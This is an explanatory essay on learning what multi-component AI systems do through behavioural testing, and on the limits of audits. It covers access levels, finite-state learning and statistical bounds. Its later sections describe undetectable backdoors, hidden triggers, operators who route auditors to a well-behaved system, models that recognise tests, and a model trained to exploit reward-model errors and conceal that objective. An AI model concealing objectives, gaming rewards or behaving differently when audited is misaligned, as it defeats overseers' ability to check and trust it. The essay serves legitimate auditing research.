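# Learning what a large AI system does by testing its behaviour when no one knows the whole system

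## Black boxes, kinds of access, and systems that no one knows whole

Behavioural probing means finding out what a system does without looking inside it. An investigator chooses inputs, observes the outputs and infers how the system behaves. Engineers and doctors worked this way long before artificial intelligence existed. The method matters for AI because many AI products combine software from several companies. A chatbot on a company's website may contain a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to write replies), a search tool, filters and other programs. Each separable part is a component, and a product whose output depends on several components working together is a multi-component system. A company can easily end up with a system that nobody, inside the company or outside it, understands as a whole.

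A black box is a system that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs. The term applies whether the system's inner workings are hidden or are open to inspection but too complicated to follow.

### Ashby's sealed box

W. Ross Ashby gave the black-box problem its classic form in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). An engineer receives a sealed box and has to work out what he can about its contents by applying any voltage or shock he likes to the input terminals and observing the output terminals. Ashby had real cases in mind, such as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to repair or scrap it. He thought a clinician faces the same problem when questioning a patient with brain damage and listening to the answers.

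The investigator works from a dated record of inputs and outputs, which Ashby named the protocol. In his imaginary example, a box has fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second; at 11.19 he pushes over a switch marked K and the note rises to 480. Ashby held that all the knowledge anyone can get from the box comes from rearranging this record. The experimenter can sort and tabulate the entries and look for regularities, but he cannot learn about a switch he never touched. Even a complete table of behaviour would not tell him how the box is wired, because many different circuits can behave alike.

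Sometimes the same input produces different outputs, as often happens with language models, which usually pick their words partly at random. Ashby suggested two ways for an investigator to proceed. He can take more variables into account, like a chemist whose erratic results become regular once he allows for traces of chloride, or he can stop trying to predict each step and look for stable averages over a long record.

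Ashby also defined the size of a system relative to its observer. A system is "very large" if a particular observer, with particular resources, cannot completely observe it, control it or calculate its future. A flask of gas was very large for a nineteenth-century physicist, even though nobody had restricted his access to it. Two observers of the same very large system may describe different behaviour and both be right, because they attend to different variables. On this view, the job of science is to co-ordinate their partial findings.

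### The model and the system around it

People often write "the AI" for both a language model and the product that contains it, which causes trouble when something goes wrong. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, laws and technical standards and found that many of them blur the boundary between the two. They propose working definitions for today's neural networks. A model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the scheme of calculation that uses them). A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

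Most cases are easy to classify under these definitions. The parameters belong to the model. The system prompt (standing instructions that a company gives the model before any user writes) and any database of documents that the model draws on belong to the system but not to the model. A user's question belongs to neither, since it is only data that the system processes.

The distinction between a model and the system around it can determine who is to blame for an output. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the application AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers because it found that the components around the model had elicited the output.

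Most checking nevertheless covers only the model. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite a count in which over 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. They also searched 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept 58 that dealt with how parts work together. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024, so it misses recent work.

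### A bank's assistant

Imagine a bank that puts an assistant on its website. It has four components, each from a different supplier:

- a router, which decides where each question goes;
- a document search, which finds relevant passages in the bank's own papers;
- a language model, which writes a draft answer;
- an output filter, which checks the draft and removes what the bank does not want to say.

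The bank wrote the system prompt and uploaded the documents.

A customer asks whether she can take money out of her two-year savings account early. The router labels this a savings question and sends it to the document search, which returns three passages from the terms of the account. The language model receives the bank's instructions, the question and the passages, and drafts four sentences. They tell her that she can withdraw early, how to do it, that she will lose 90 days' interest, and that she may want to wait. The filter is meant to remove anything that resembles personal financial advice, and it deletes the last two sentences. The customer reads only that she can withdraw the money and how to do it, so she withdraws it and loses 90 days' interest.

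| Party | What it sees of this exchange | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her question and a two-sentence answer | That the assistant has components at all |
| Bank | The question, the final answer, its own instructions and documents | The passages found and the draft |
| Router supplier | The question and the label | Everything that happened afterwards |
| Search supplier | The search request and the three passages | What the model made of them |
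| Model supplier | Instructions, question, passages and draft | What the customer finally read |
| Filter supplier | The draft and the shortened text | The question, and so the importance of the missing sentence |

In the table, the bank's log keeps only the question and the final answer. A bank could set up its system to store the messages between components too, and would then see much more. The customer is left with at least four possible explanations for the missing penalty. The router may have sent the question to the wrong place, the search may have found an old leaflet that doesn't mention a penalty, the model may have left the penalty out, or the filter may have cut it.

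The bank is an invented example, but arrangements like it are common. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation provides the model, another hosts it and a third adds guardrails and specialist knowledge. They conclude that typically no party can observe all the components and their interactions. They add that the number of components depends on the observer. A content-moderation service looks like one part to an outside auditor, while its own staff see a model, several filters and a queue for human review. The bank's filter could likewise have its own suppliers.

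*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) takes the same view and adds that insiders and outsiders each miss something. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may never appear in controlled tests. Both works argue from how companies assemble such products. This doesn't establish how often an organisation lacks full knowledge of its own system, which interviews and surveys would be better suited to measure.

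### Three reasons for not knowing

Ignorance about the bank's assistant can have three quite different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

**Unreadable computation.** The model supplier has every parameter and can record every calculation, but it may still be unable to explain in terms a person can follow why the draft came out as it did. This is because the model is very large in Ashby's sense, even for its makers, as the gas was for the physicist, and not because anyone is hiding anything. The remedy is research, above all in interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a model that produce its behaviour. Until that research succeeds, investigators can still study the model statistically from outside. A law that forced the supplier to publish the parameters might help by letting more people work on the problem, but they would start from the same unreadable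 numbers.

When knowledge of a system is **distributed**, each party knows some components and none knows the whole. In the savings case, the decisive facts are easy to read, but they are in separate records. The model supplier's record shows a sentence about the penalty, and the filter supplier's record shows its deletion. Someone has to compare the two, so the remedy is to pool records and make someone responsible for the whole system.

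Ashby gives a reason to expect this to work. If investigators have established how each of several boxes responds, and they connect the boxes in a known pattern by known links, they can predict how the whole will behave. Neumann and Singh sound much less hopeful. They compare AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which a cook may be unable to say which ingredient tastes off because the fault may lie in the combination. In one of their examples, an employee writes to a workplace chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, another service classifies the case as a crisis, and his passing complaint ends up as a formal report.

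The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ashby's prediction requires knowing how each part responds to everything the other parts might send it, and suppliers rarely know that. The bank's filter supplier might have tested thousands of drafts for forbidden advice without checking whether the remaining sentences still answered the question. Pooling what the suppliers already know will solve some cases, but others will need tests of the assembled system. Aerospace certification already follows this principle. Davis and colleagues report that system-level faults require system-level tests.

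Information is **withheld** when someone has it and does not share it. The filter supplier may keep its rules secret from the bank because rivals would copy them or users would learn to write text that gets past them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) observes that some leading developers have kept most details of their models private, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* attributes growing secrecy to competition. The remedy is permission or compulsion, through a contract, a voluntary agreement or a statute, rather than scientific progress.

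All three can apply to a single product. The bank's filter might be a trained model that its own supplier cannot fully explain, connected to a document search the supplier has never seen and governed by rules the supplier will not disclose. Access to one part does not give access to the rest. Neumann and Singh point out that a developer can let anyone download a model's parameters while the software around the model remains a black box.

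### Kinds of access

What investigators can learn about a system depends heavily on what its owners let them see. Casper and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and added outside-the-box access, which concerns how people built and run a system.

| Access | What the investigator gets | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to send inputs and examine outputs | Typing questions into the assistant and reading the answers |
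| Grey-box | Limited information from inside, such as some internal activity or the probabilities of candidate words | Seeing how close the language model came to a different draft |
| White-box | Full access to parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Examining the language model itself |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Reading the filter's rules and the bank's system prompt |

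In the first three rows, white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states this explicitly and treats outside-the-box access as separate. An investigator could have every parameter of the language model but no right to read any documents. In the savings case, the documents would be more useful, because the answer is in the filter's log.

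Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access", in which investigators can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This is meant to address developers' fear of leaks. Even with black-box access, evaluators can sometimes read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

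These definitions fit a single model better than a system made of several parts. An investigator may have white-box access to the bank's language model, black-box access to the filter and no separate access to the router. With only black-box access to the whole assistant, an investigator also can't see where one component ends and the next begins. Casper and colleagues note that this prevents an auditor from studying an output filter apart from the rest. They conclude that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, though how much access an audit needs is still disputed.

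*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" in a second sense, for the position of a firm that deploys somebody else's model and has the logs, prompts and document store but cannot see inside the model. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, access to these materials mostly counts as outside-the-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* explicitly lists logs in that category. This section uses "grey-box" as defined in the table.

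### What an investigator may ask

"How does the assistant work?" is too vague to investigate. The savings case breaks down into narrower questions, which need different evidence.

The plainest question is what the system does. One saved conversation proves that the assistant can omit the penalty, but measuring how often it does so takes repetition. If an investigator asks the customer's question 200 times and the penalty is missing from 14 answers, the rate is 7% for that wording in that period, and other wordings may give another rate. To find the conditions that lead to omissions, the investigator changes the type of account, the phrasing or the language of the question and checks whether the omission rate changes, much as Ashby's chemist tests for chloride. The investigator might find, for example, that the assistant omits the penalty only when the draft also suggests waiting.

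All of this is possible with black-box access and patience. Finding the responsible component is harder, because a fault in any of the four components could explain the customer's two sentences. The investigator needs the records that passed between components, or needs to be able to replace or switch off one component and see what changes.

"Why" is the most ambiguous question. It may ask what in the draft caused the filter to delete a factual sentence, or it may ask about a human decision, such as who wrote a rule that treats a penalty as advice and whether anyone at the bank approved it. No number of test questions will reveal that decision, because the information is in an email or somebody's memory.

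Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident, similar to the bank's, to show how much the answers depend on the investigator's position. A financial adviser's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. Possible causes include poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store and a weakness in the checks on transactions. The advisory firm can compare its logs and replay the parts it controls. The model's provider can test whether the training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs, and may have to draw much less certain conclusions from a substitute model built to imitate the assistant. If the provider has updated the model without announcing it, the regulator may be unable to reproduce the behaviour at all.

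## Theory: what inputs and outputs can and cannot settle

Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that an investigator with only black-box access to a system cannot remove all doubt about it just by asking more questions. The investigator must also know something about the system in advance, and much of the theory concerns what that knowledge must be.

### Machines that behave alike

The American mathematician Edward Moore took up the sealed-box problem in 1956, the same year as Ashby. *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* deals with machines that have a finite number of internal states. A state is everything the machine retains of its past. Each input either moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one, and the experimenter sees only the outputs.

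Take three machines with a single button. Every press produces a red or a green flash, and every machine starts in state 1.

| State | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, go to 2 | red, go to 2 | red, go to 2 |
| 2 | green, go to 1 | green, go to 3 | green, go to 3 |
| 3 | none | red, go to 4 | red, go to 4 |
| 4 | none | green, go to 1 | green, go to 5 |
| 5 | none | none | red, stay in 5 |

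Machines A and B alternate between red and green forever. B has twice as many states, but no series of presses can reveal the extra ones. Machine C also alternates for five presses, but on the sixth it flashes red where A flashes green, so an experimenter who stopped at five would have mistaken it for A. Stopping at six is no safer in general, because a larger machine could alternate for six million presses and then stick on one colour. Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently later.

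An upper limit on the number of states changes this. If two machines with n and m states are run from their starting states and their outputs ever differ, they differ within n + m − 1 inputs. An experimenter who knows that the box has at most five states, and wants to know whether it behaves like the two-state machine A, therefore needs 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 presses. If all six flashes alternate, the box will alternate for ever. But the experimenter cannot infer the limit of five from the flashes and has to get it from another source, such as the designer or the size of the memory chip.

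### Three assistants, one refusal

The bank's assistant is a similar case to machines A and B. Suppose a customer asks which fund to buy and the assistant replies, "I'm sorry, I can't give investment advice." At least three designs would produce that reply.

| Version | What happens inside | Component that decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The router recognises a request for advice and returns a fixed sentence. The language model never receives the question. | Router |
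| 2 | The system prompt tells the language model to answer such requests with the fixed sentence. | Language model, on the bank's instructions |
| 3 | The language model recommends a fund. The filter replaces the draft with the fixed sentence. | Output filter |

If the three versions refuse exactly the same requests in the same words, no one can tell them apart by asking more questions. The bank still has reason to care which one it owns. In version 3, a recommendation exists in the model supplier's records, and similar ones would reach customers if the bank switched to a weaker filter. If the assistant wrongly refuses to explain a fee, complaining to the model supplier will help only in version 2.

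Ashby's advice to take more variables into account may help a little. The delay before a refusal is also an output, and version 1 might refuse in a tenth of a second while version 3 might take several seconds. But to interpret the delay, the investigator needs to know which designs are possible and how fast each would be. A bank can also easily add a delay. Exchanging a component or consulting a plan of the system would be more direct.

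*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls such a plan the model "skeleton". It shows an auditor the type of model, how many components there are and how they interact, but not the trained parameters. When the social media platform X published the skeleton of its recommendation system, outsiders learned that it drew half of a user's content from accounts the user followed. A skeleton cannot replace behavioural tests, because systems with the same skeleton can behave very differently. The bank's plan would show that a filter exists, but the investigator would still have to find out how often it deletes a fact.

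### Learning a machine by asking about it

Moore's result leaves open how an investigator should choose the questions. The computer scientist Dana Angluin gave the standard answer in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), which describes a procedure, now called L* ("L-star"), that learns an unknown finite-state machine exactly. It relies on a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner picks a sequence of inputs and asks what the machine does with it. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete hypothesis about the machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a sequence for which the hypothesis gives the wrong output.

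D'Souza (2020), in *Model Learning*, works through an example that can be pictured as a box with two buttons, a and b, and a lamp. The lamp is lit whenever the user has pressed each button an even number of times, with zero counting as even. The learner does not know this rule but can reset the box before each new sequence of presses.

1. The learner looks at the lamp before pressing anything and finds it lit. After a it is dark, and after b it is dark. The box must have at least two states.
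2. The learner tries aa (lit) and ab (dark). A two-state machine fits all of this: either button turns the lamp off, and once it is off, a turns it on again and b does nothing. The learner submits this hypothesis. The teacher rejects it with the counterexample bb, after which the real lamp is lit.
3. The learner adds bb to its records, tries some longer sequences, and finds a contradiction. It had treated "after a" and "after b" as one state because the lamp is dark in both. But a further press of a lights the lamp in the former case and leaves it dark in the latter, so they must be two states. From now on the learner records the lamp after each sequence and also after one more a.
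4. The records now fit a three-state machine. The teacher rejects it with abb, after which the hypothesis predicts a lit lamp and the real one is dark.
5. The same reasoning separates "after b" from "after ab", since one more b lights the lamp only in the former case. The learner submits a machine with four states, and the teacher accepts it.

The four states differ in what the lamp would do next:

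| Sequence so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more a | Lamp after one more b |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | lit | dark | dark |
| a | dark | lit | dark |
| b | dark | dark | lit |
| ab | dark | dark | dark |

Three of the four states look identical from the lamp alone. The learner tells them apart by how the lamp responds to later button presses, without inspecting the machine's internals. The run takes 27 different button sequences and three equivalence queries. D'Souza also gives general bounds. For a machine with n states, the learner submits at most n hypotheses, because each counterexample adds at least one state. The total work grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample, so the method is fast for most purposes.

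A real investigator can make membership queries, at least if the system can be restarted and always responds to the same sequence in the same way. Equivalence queries are the problem, because to answer one, someone would have to know the whole machine and compare it with the hypothesis. Nobody knows the whole of the bank's assistant, and if somebody did, the investigator could ask that person how it works.

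Engineers who use L* therefore imitate the teacher by testing, as Vaandrager describes in a 2017 review that D'Souza reproduces in part. A program runs a finite number of input sequences on both the real system and the hypothesis, and any disagreement is a counterexample. If the tests find none, the learner accepts the hypothesis, but this does not guarantee that the hypothesis is correct. A finite set of tests can be complete only if the number of states is assumed to have a limit, as Moore's result would suggest.

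### A trigger of ten letters

How much the missing teacher matters depends on how well a machine can hide unusual behaviour. Suppose the bank's assistant behaves perfectly unless a customer's whole message is one particular string of ten lower-case letters, in which case it reveals another customer's balance. There are 26 choices for each letter, so the number of possible strings is

26^10 = 141,167,095,653,376, or about 1.4 × 10^14.

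At 1,000 queries a second, trying every ten-letter string would take about 4,500 years, and finding the right one would take more than 2,200 years on average. An eleventh letter would multiply these times by 26.

Knowing that the machine is small would not solve the investigator's problem. A machine that recognises the string needs only eleven states: one for each number of correct letters so far, from none to nine, and one for having seen a wrong letter. A teacher would end the search with a single answer, because the trigger is the only counterexample to the hypothesis that the assistant always behaves well. L* is therefore fast largely because it has a teacher, which no outsider has.

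A fixed string is among the harder triggers to find by testing. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists others that earlier researchers planted in models, including sentence patterns, writing styles and statistical regularities spread over many words. A trigger that many ordinary messages satisfy is likely to go off by accident during testing, but it is harder to block because an attacker can always write another message that fits.

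### What clean tests establish

If exhaustive search is impractical, an investigator can settle for a weaker conclusion. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's standard, under which a learner sees randomly drawn examples and must find a hypothesis that is probably approximately correct. In testing, the investigator can similarly ask how often a system could be failing, given the tests so far, rather than whether it ever fails.

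Suppose each request has a probability p of producing a failure. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The investigator looks for the largest p that would still give a clean run at least 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.1%, so a service that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day.

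| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures a day at 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

With only 3,000 clean tests, we can't rule out a failure rate just below 0.1%, at which nearly 10,000 customers would suffer a failure each day. The bound does not mean that this many probably do, and the true number may be zero.

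The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent random draws from the same mixture of requests that customers send. A hundred rewordings of one question may amount to little more than one test. The system must also stay the same during and after the tests, and it must respond to test questions as it does to customers' questions. The investigator must be able to recognise a failure, which can be difficult when the failure is a missing sentence about a penalty.

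An average can also hide a group of people for whom the system always fails. Suppose 0.1% of the bank's customers write in Welsh and the assistant answers all of them wrongly. A random sample of 3,000 questions has about a 5% chance of containing no Welsh. An investigator who suspected a language problem would find it with a handful of questions in Welsh, but could not tell from those questions alone what share of all customers it affects.

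The ten-letter trigger shows the opposite difficulty. Customers almost never type random strings, so the failure rate in ordinary traffic is close to zero and the 3/n bound on that rate holds, but the bound does not protect against a thief who knows the string.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

Someone might plant such a trigger on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on a random sample of past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering the application. The company could sell rejected applicants a service that adjusts the last digits of the amount they ask for, so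 that the bank always approves the loan.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results, which concern investigators with different access.

A malicious supplier can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered program checks whether small details of each input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it passes the input to the original model. An investigator who can only query the original and altered programs cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. Even someone who has seen inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make another such input.

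For certain learning methods, the supplier can hide a backdoor even from an investigator who has the complete model and its training data. The supplier follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The main proof covers Random Fourier Features, a method that describes data with many randomly chosen waves and learns how to combine them. A similar proof covers simple neural networks with one hidden layer.

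Both kinds of result rest on assumptions from cryptography. The query-only result requires a signature scheme that nobody without the key can forge. The inspection result for random waves requires that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors has no efficient solution, and the one for neural networks requires the same of a problem that involves finding sparse patterns in noisy data. In both cases the investigator lacks the key, and their running time may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. An investigator with unlimited time could try every input.

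Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier has to assume the risk of a backdoor. This is sound as a conclusion about what testing can rule out, but it doesn't show how common backdoors are, and the full-inspection proofs do not extend to the large language models in today's products. The query-only result is more worrying for a multi-component system because the backdoor can be added to any existing model. In the bank's assistant, a supplier could put a signature check in the router without changing the language model.

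The bank could also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. It could retrain the classifier a little, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature version of the backdoor can survive this. They find that adding random noise to each input before the model processes it works better, provided the bank knows roughly how large a change to the input the backdoor needs. However, a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works.

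A common way to plant a backdoor is to slip examples with chosen answers into the training data. In a preprint of October 2026, Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot use this method to install a secret rule that a defender could never work out. If training on m labelled examples is enough to make the model follow the rule, then the training procedure is itself a way of learning the rule from m examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy. Training therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn.

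In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko compared an easy secret rule with a cryptographically hard one. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was easy, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

The proof helps a defender who has white-box access and examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, perhaps from an incident, but not an outsider who has seen only good behaviour. Kaneko also excludes products that hand the secret check to another service while they run, and regards these as a matter of controlling network connections. Such connections are ordinary in a multi-component system. The bank's assistant sends every customer's question through several companies, any of which could perform the check.

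### Operators who answer auditors differently

The auditor's identity can also be a hidden trigger. A company that recognises the auditor's account can route the auditor's questions to a well-behaved system and everyone else's to a different one. The auditor's 3,000 clean tests then support a tight bound on the first system's failure rate, but they don't bound the failure rate of the system customers use.

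Cen and Alur trust black-box results more than they should. In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of their work, they point out that people can behave differently during an audit, but call black-box results from AI "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. They keep this guarantee in the 2024 version, but list ensuring that audit evidence reflects the deployed system among the remaining problems. The guarantee holds only if the auditor's questions reach the system that customers use and nothing in that system treats those questions differently from customers' questions. A language model may detect a test without any help from its operator, which weakens the guarantee further.

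Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) studied a service that must explain its decisions to people who can reach it only over a network. They compared it to a nightclub bouncer, who can turn someone away for one reason and give another. A service that discriminates can likewise leave the forbidden factor out of its explanation, and no single explanation will expose the discrimination. Someone who collected many explanations might find two that contradict each other, but Le Merrer and Trédan found that this was unlikely in practical settings.

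Yan and Zhang (2022) considered an operator that is bound by the answers it has given but free in everything else. For example, a lender might have 500 applicants in a northern district and 500 in a southern one. An auditor asks about 100 from each, and the lender approves 60 in both groups. The lender then stands by those 200 decisions, approves all the remaining northerners and rejects all the remaining southerners. The overall approval rate is 92% in the north (460 of 500) and 12% in the south (60 of 500), even though every answer the auditor received was true.

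The outcome is very different if the auditor knows that the lender uses a simple rule, such as approving everyone whose income is above a fixed amount. The auditor sorts the 1,000 applicants by income and asks about the one in the middle. If the lender approves that person, the cut-off is lower, and the auditor next asks about the middle of the lower half. Ten such questions are enough to find the cut-off, and with it the decision for all 1,000 people. The lender then can't change any of these decisions without contradicting an answer or abandoning the rule. Yan and Zhang designed audits that use such knowledge to choose the questions that most restrict which models an operator could still be using.

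Whether this works for AI products depends on how flexible their models are. Godinot and colleagues (2024) proved that if an operator's models can fit any data, no method of choosing questions is better than random sampling for estimating properties such as the difference in approval rates. Modern neural networks are very flexible, so auditing the bank's assistant is probably much more like the 92% and 12% case than the simple cut-off.

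In practice, auditors can make themselves hard to recognise. Cen and Alur describe "sock puppet" audits, in which programs impersonate ordinary users of a platform. Auditors can also compare official test answers with answers that real customers have saved. Neither method protects against an operator that changes the system after the audit, so auditors have to repeat the tests.

### Real systems have structure

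These impossibility results show that, in the worst case, some machine, trigger or operator would defeat the investigator. But investigators usually have reason to think their system is more ordinary. For example, Moore's experimenter needed a limit on the number of states, and for many real devices it is reasonable to assume a low one.

The review that D'Souza reproduces reports several successes of this kind. Researchers built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking, and used a learning program to infer how the reader behaved. The program produced a state machine with four states, which revealed a security flaw. The newer version had three states and no such flaw. Another team used between 855 and 1,696 queries per card to learn how bank and credit cards from several European countries behaved. The resulting state machines had four to eight states, and the team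 found some peculiarities but no security problems.

Researchers at Philips used the method when they replaced old control software for medical imaging equipment. They learned a model of the old software and a model of the new, then compared the two models automatically. They checked each difference against the real software to see whether a model was wrong or the two programs really disagreed. This revealed faults in both the old and the new software. The case resembles the bank's problem because nobody had to know fully how either program worked.

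A chatbot is much harder to study this way because it accepts almost any text, may answer the same question in different words, and can be affected by the conversation so far. An investigator can simplify the task by grouping similar questions and recording only whether the chatbot answered, refused or left out the penalty. The review describes the same kind of translation layer between learner and system for software with too many possible inputs. The resulting small model of the chatbot describes the groups, so it will miss any behaviour that depends on a distinction the investigator did not make. For example, a group called "questions about savings" would hide the effect of a single word in one Welsh message.

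### Testing a definite claim

Most investigators need to know only whether a system meets some requirement, so they do not need a complete model of it. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether data are compatible with a claim. They write the requirement as a function g of the system f, and call the system compliant if g(f) is zero or less.

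Suppose a regulator requires that the bank's assistant omit the withdrawal penalty in no more than 1% of its answers to questions about early withdrawal. Then g(f) is the omission rate minus 0.01. This rate depends only on the questions and answers, so the auditor can test the claim without knowing that the assistant has components such as routers or filters.

Cen and Alur break the procedure into four parts: evidence, a rule for deciding, a tolerance for error and a set of assumptions about how the evidence arises. Suppose the auditor sends 500 randomly chosen questions about early withdrawal. An assistant exactly at the permitted limit would omit the penalty about five times on average, and ten or more times in only about 3% of such audits. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly finding a breach by a compliant assistant therefore needs at least ten omissions to find a breach.

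This calculation assumes that the bank complies unless the evidence shows otherwise. The law could instead make the bank prove that it complies. With the same 5% tolerance, the bank would then need at most one omission in 500, a result that an assistant at the 1% limit would rarely achieve.

| Omissions in 500 questions | If the law presumes compliance | If the law presumes a breach |
|---|---|---|
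| 0 or 1 | No breach shown | Compliance shown |
| 2 to 9 | No breach shown | Compliance not shown |
| 10 or more | Breach shown | Compliance not shown |

For anything from two to nine omissions, the verdict depends on who bears the burden of proof. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur find that its rules demand enough data for a "statistically significant" result but don't specify whether the auditor should presume compliance. If the auditor does, employers benefit from handing over as little data as possible, since too little data can never prove a breach. Presuming non-compliance reverses the incentive. Cen and Alur also warn that an auditor who tests many requirements, or repeats an audit every month, will eventually find an apparent breach by chance unless the calculation accounts for the number of tests.

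This answers much of the pessimism, because a definite claim about a rate needs neither a complete model of the system nor an equivalence query. The claim still assumes that the 500 questions represent the questions that matter and that the assistant does not recognise the auditor. Cen and Alur say that an audit's error rates are undefined without a model of how the evidence arises.

The form of the requirement matters as much as the number of tests. One of Cen and Alur's examples limits the greatest harm a system may do on any input in a set, rather than the average harm. A single answer over the limit refutes the claim that a system meets this requirement. To confirm the claim by testing, the auditor would have to try every input in the set or know enough about the system's structure to skip most of them. A patient outsider can check that "the assistant omits the penalty in fewer than 1%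 of cases", but confirming by testing alone that "no message will ever make the assistant reveal another customer's balance" would again require trying all 26^10 strings.

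## Experiments with a known answer: finding behaviour that was planted

If an auditor studies the bank's assistant for a week and reports no hidden faults, either there are none or the auditor missed them. Nobody can tell which from an ordinary audit, because there is no list of the assistant's actual faults to compare the report with.

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model to behave in some unwanted way. A blue team then investigates the model without knowing what the red team did, and the organisers compare its report with what the red team actually did. If the red team also hands over some harmless models, the organisers can measure false alarms as well as misses.

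Games can also show which tools help, but this is difficult to test with human players. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains that an auditor who has learned the answer cannot play the same game again, auditors differ in skill, and there are too few experts for meaningful statistics. Researchers therefore also use investigator agents, which are AI models with tools and instructions to find out how another model behaves. An agent can play the same game hundreds of times, starting afresh each time.

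### A hidden objective and four teams

Four human teams played the game that Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The game concerns a known weakness in chatbot training. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second model that predicts how human raters would score each reply. Its predictions contain systematic errors, which a chatbot can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors of this kind, then trained it to exploit the errors and conceal that it did so.

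On the surface, such a model just has a lot of odd habits. A later replica writes numbers with needless decimal places, recommends films, urges people to vote and adds population figures after the names of countries. Anyone can collect these habits by chatting with the model, but the teams had to work out what they had in common, which was that a faulty reward model would give each one a high score.

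*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and much larger experiment, reports that three of the four teams in the earlier experiment found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show which methods led to success.

Marks and colleagues also measured how often two black-box methods revealed the secret. In one, the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the model continues a passage that discusses "the assistant" in the third person. The first method revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. With 100 samples, an investigator would have about a 70% chance of seeing at least one revealing text using the first method, and would almost certainly see one using the second.

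These rates do not carry over to a very similar model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the freely available model Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and also trained it not to reveal its objective. Both methods then almost always failed, in 100 samples each. For the first method, this is only weak evidence of a difference, since a true rate of 1.2% would produce no revealing samples in 100 about 30% of the time. For the second, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. An automated questioner did no better, even when the researchers told it the objective.

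Anthropic gave the original game to an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of single runs. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Agents often failed because they stuck to an early idea. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were crucial to success. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

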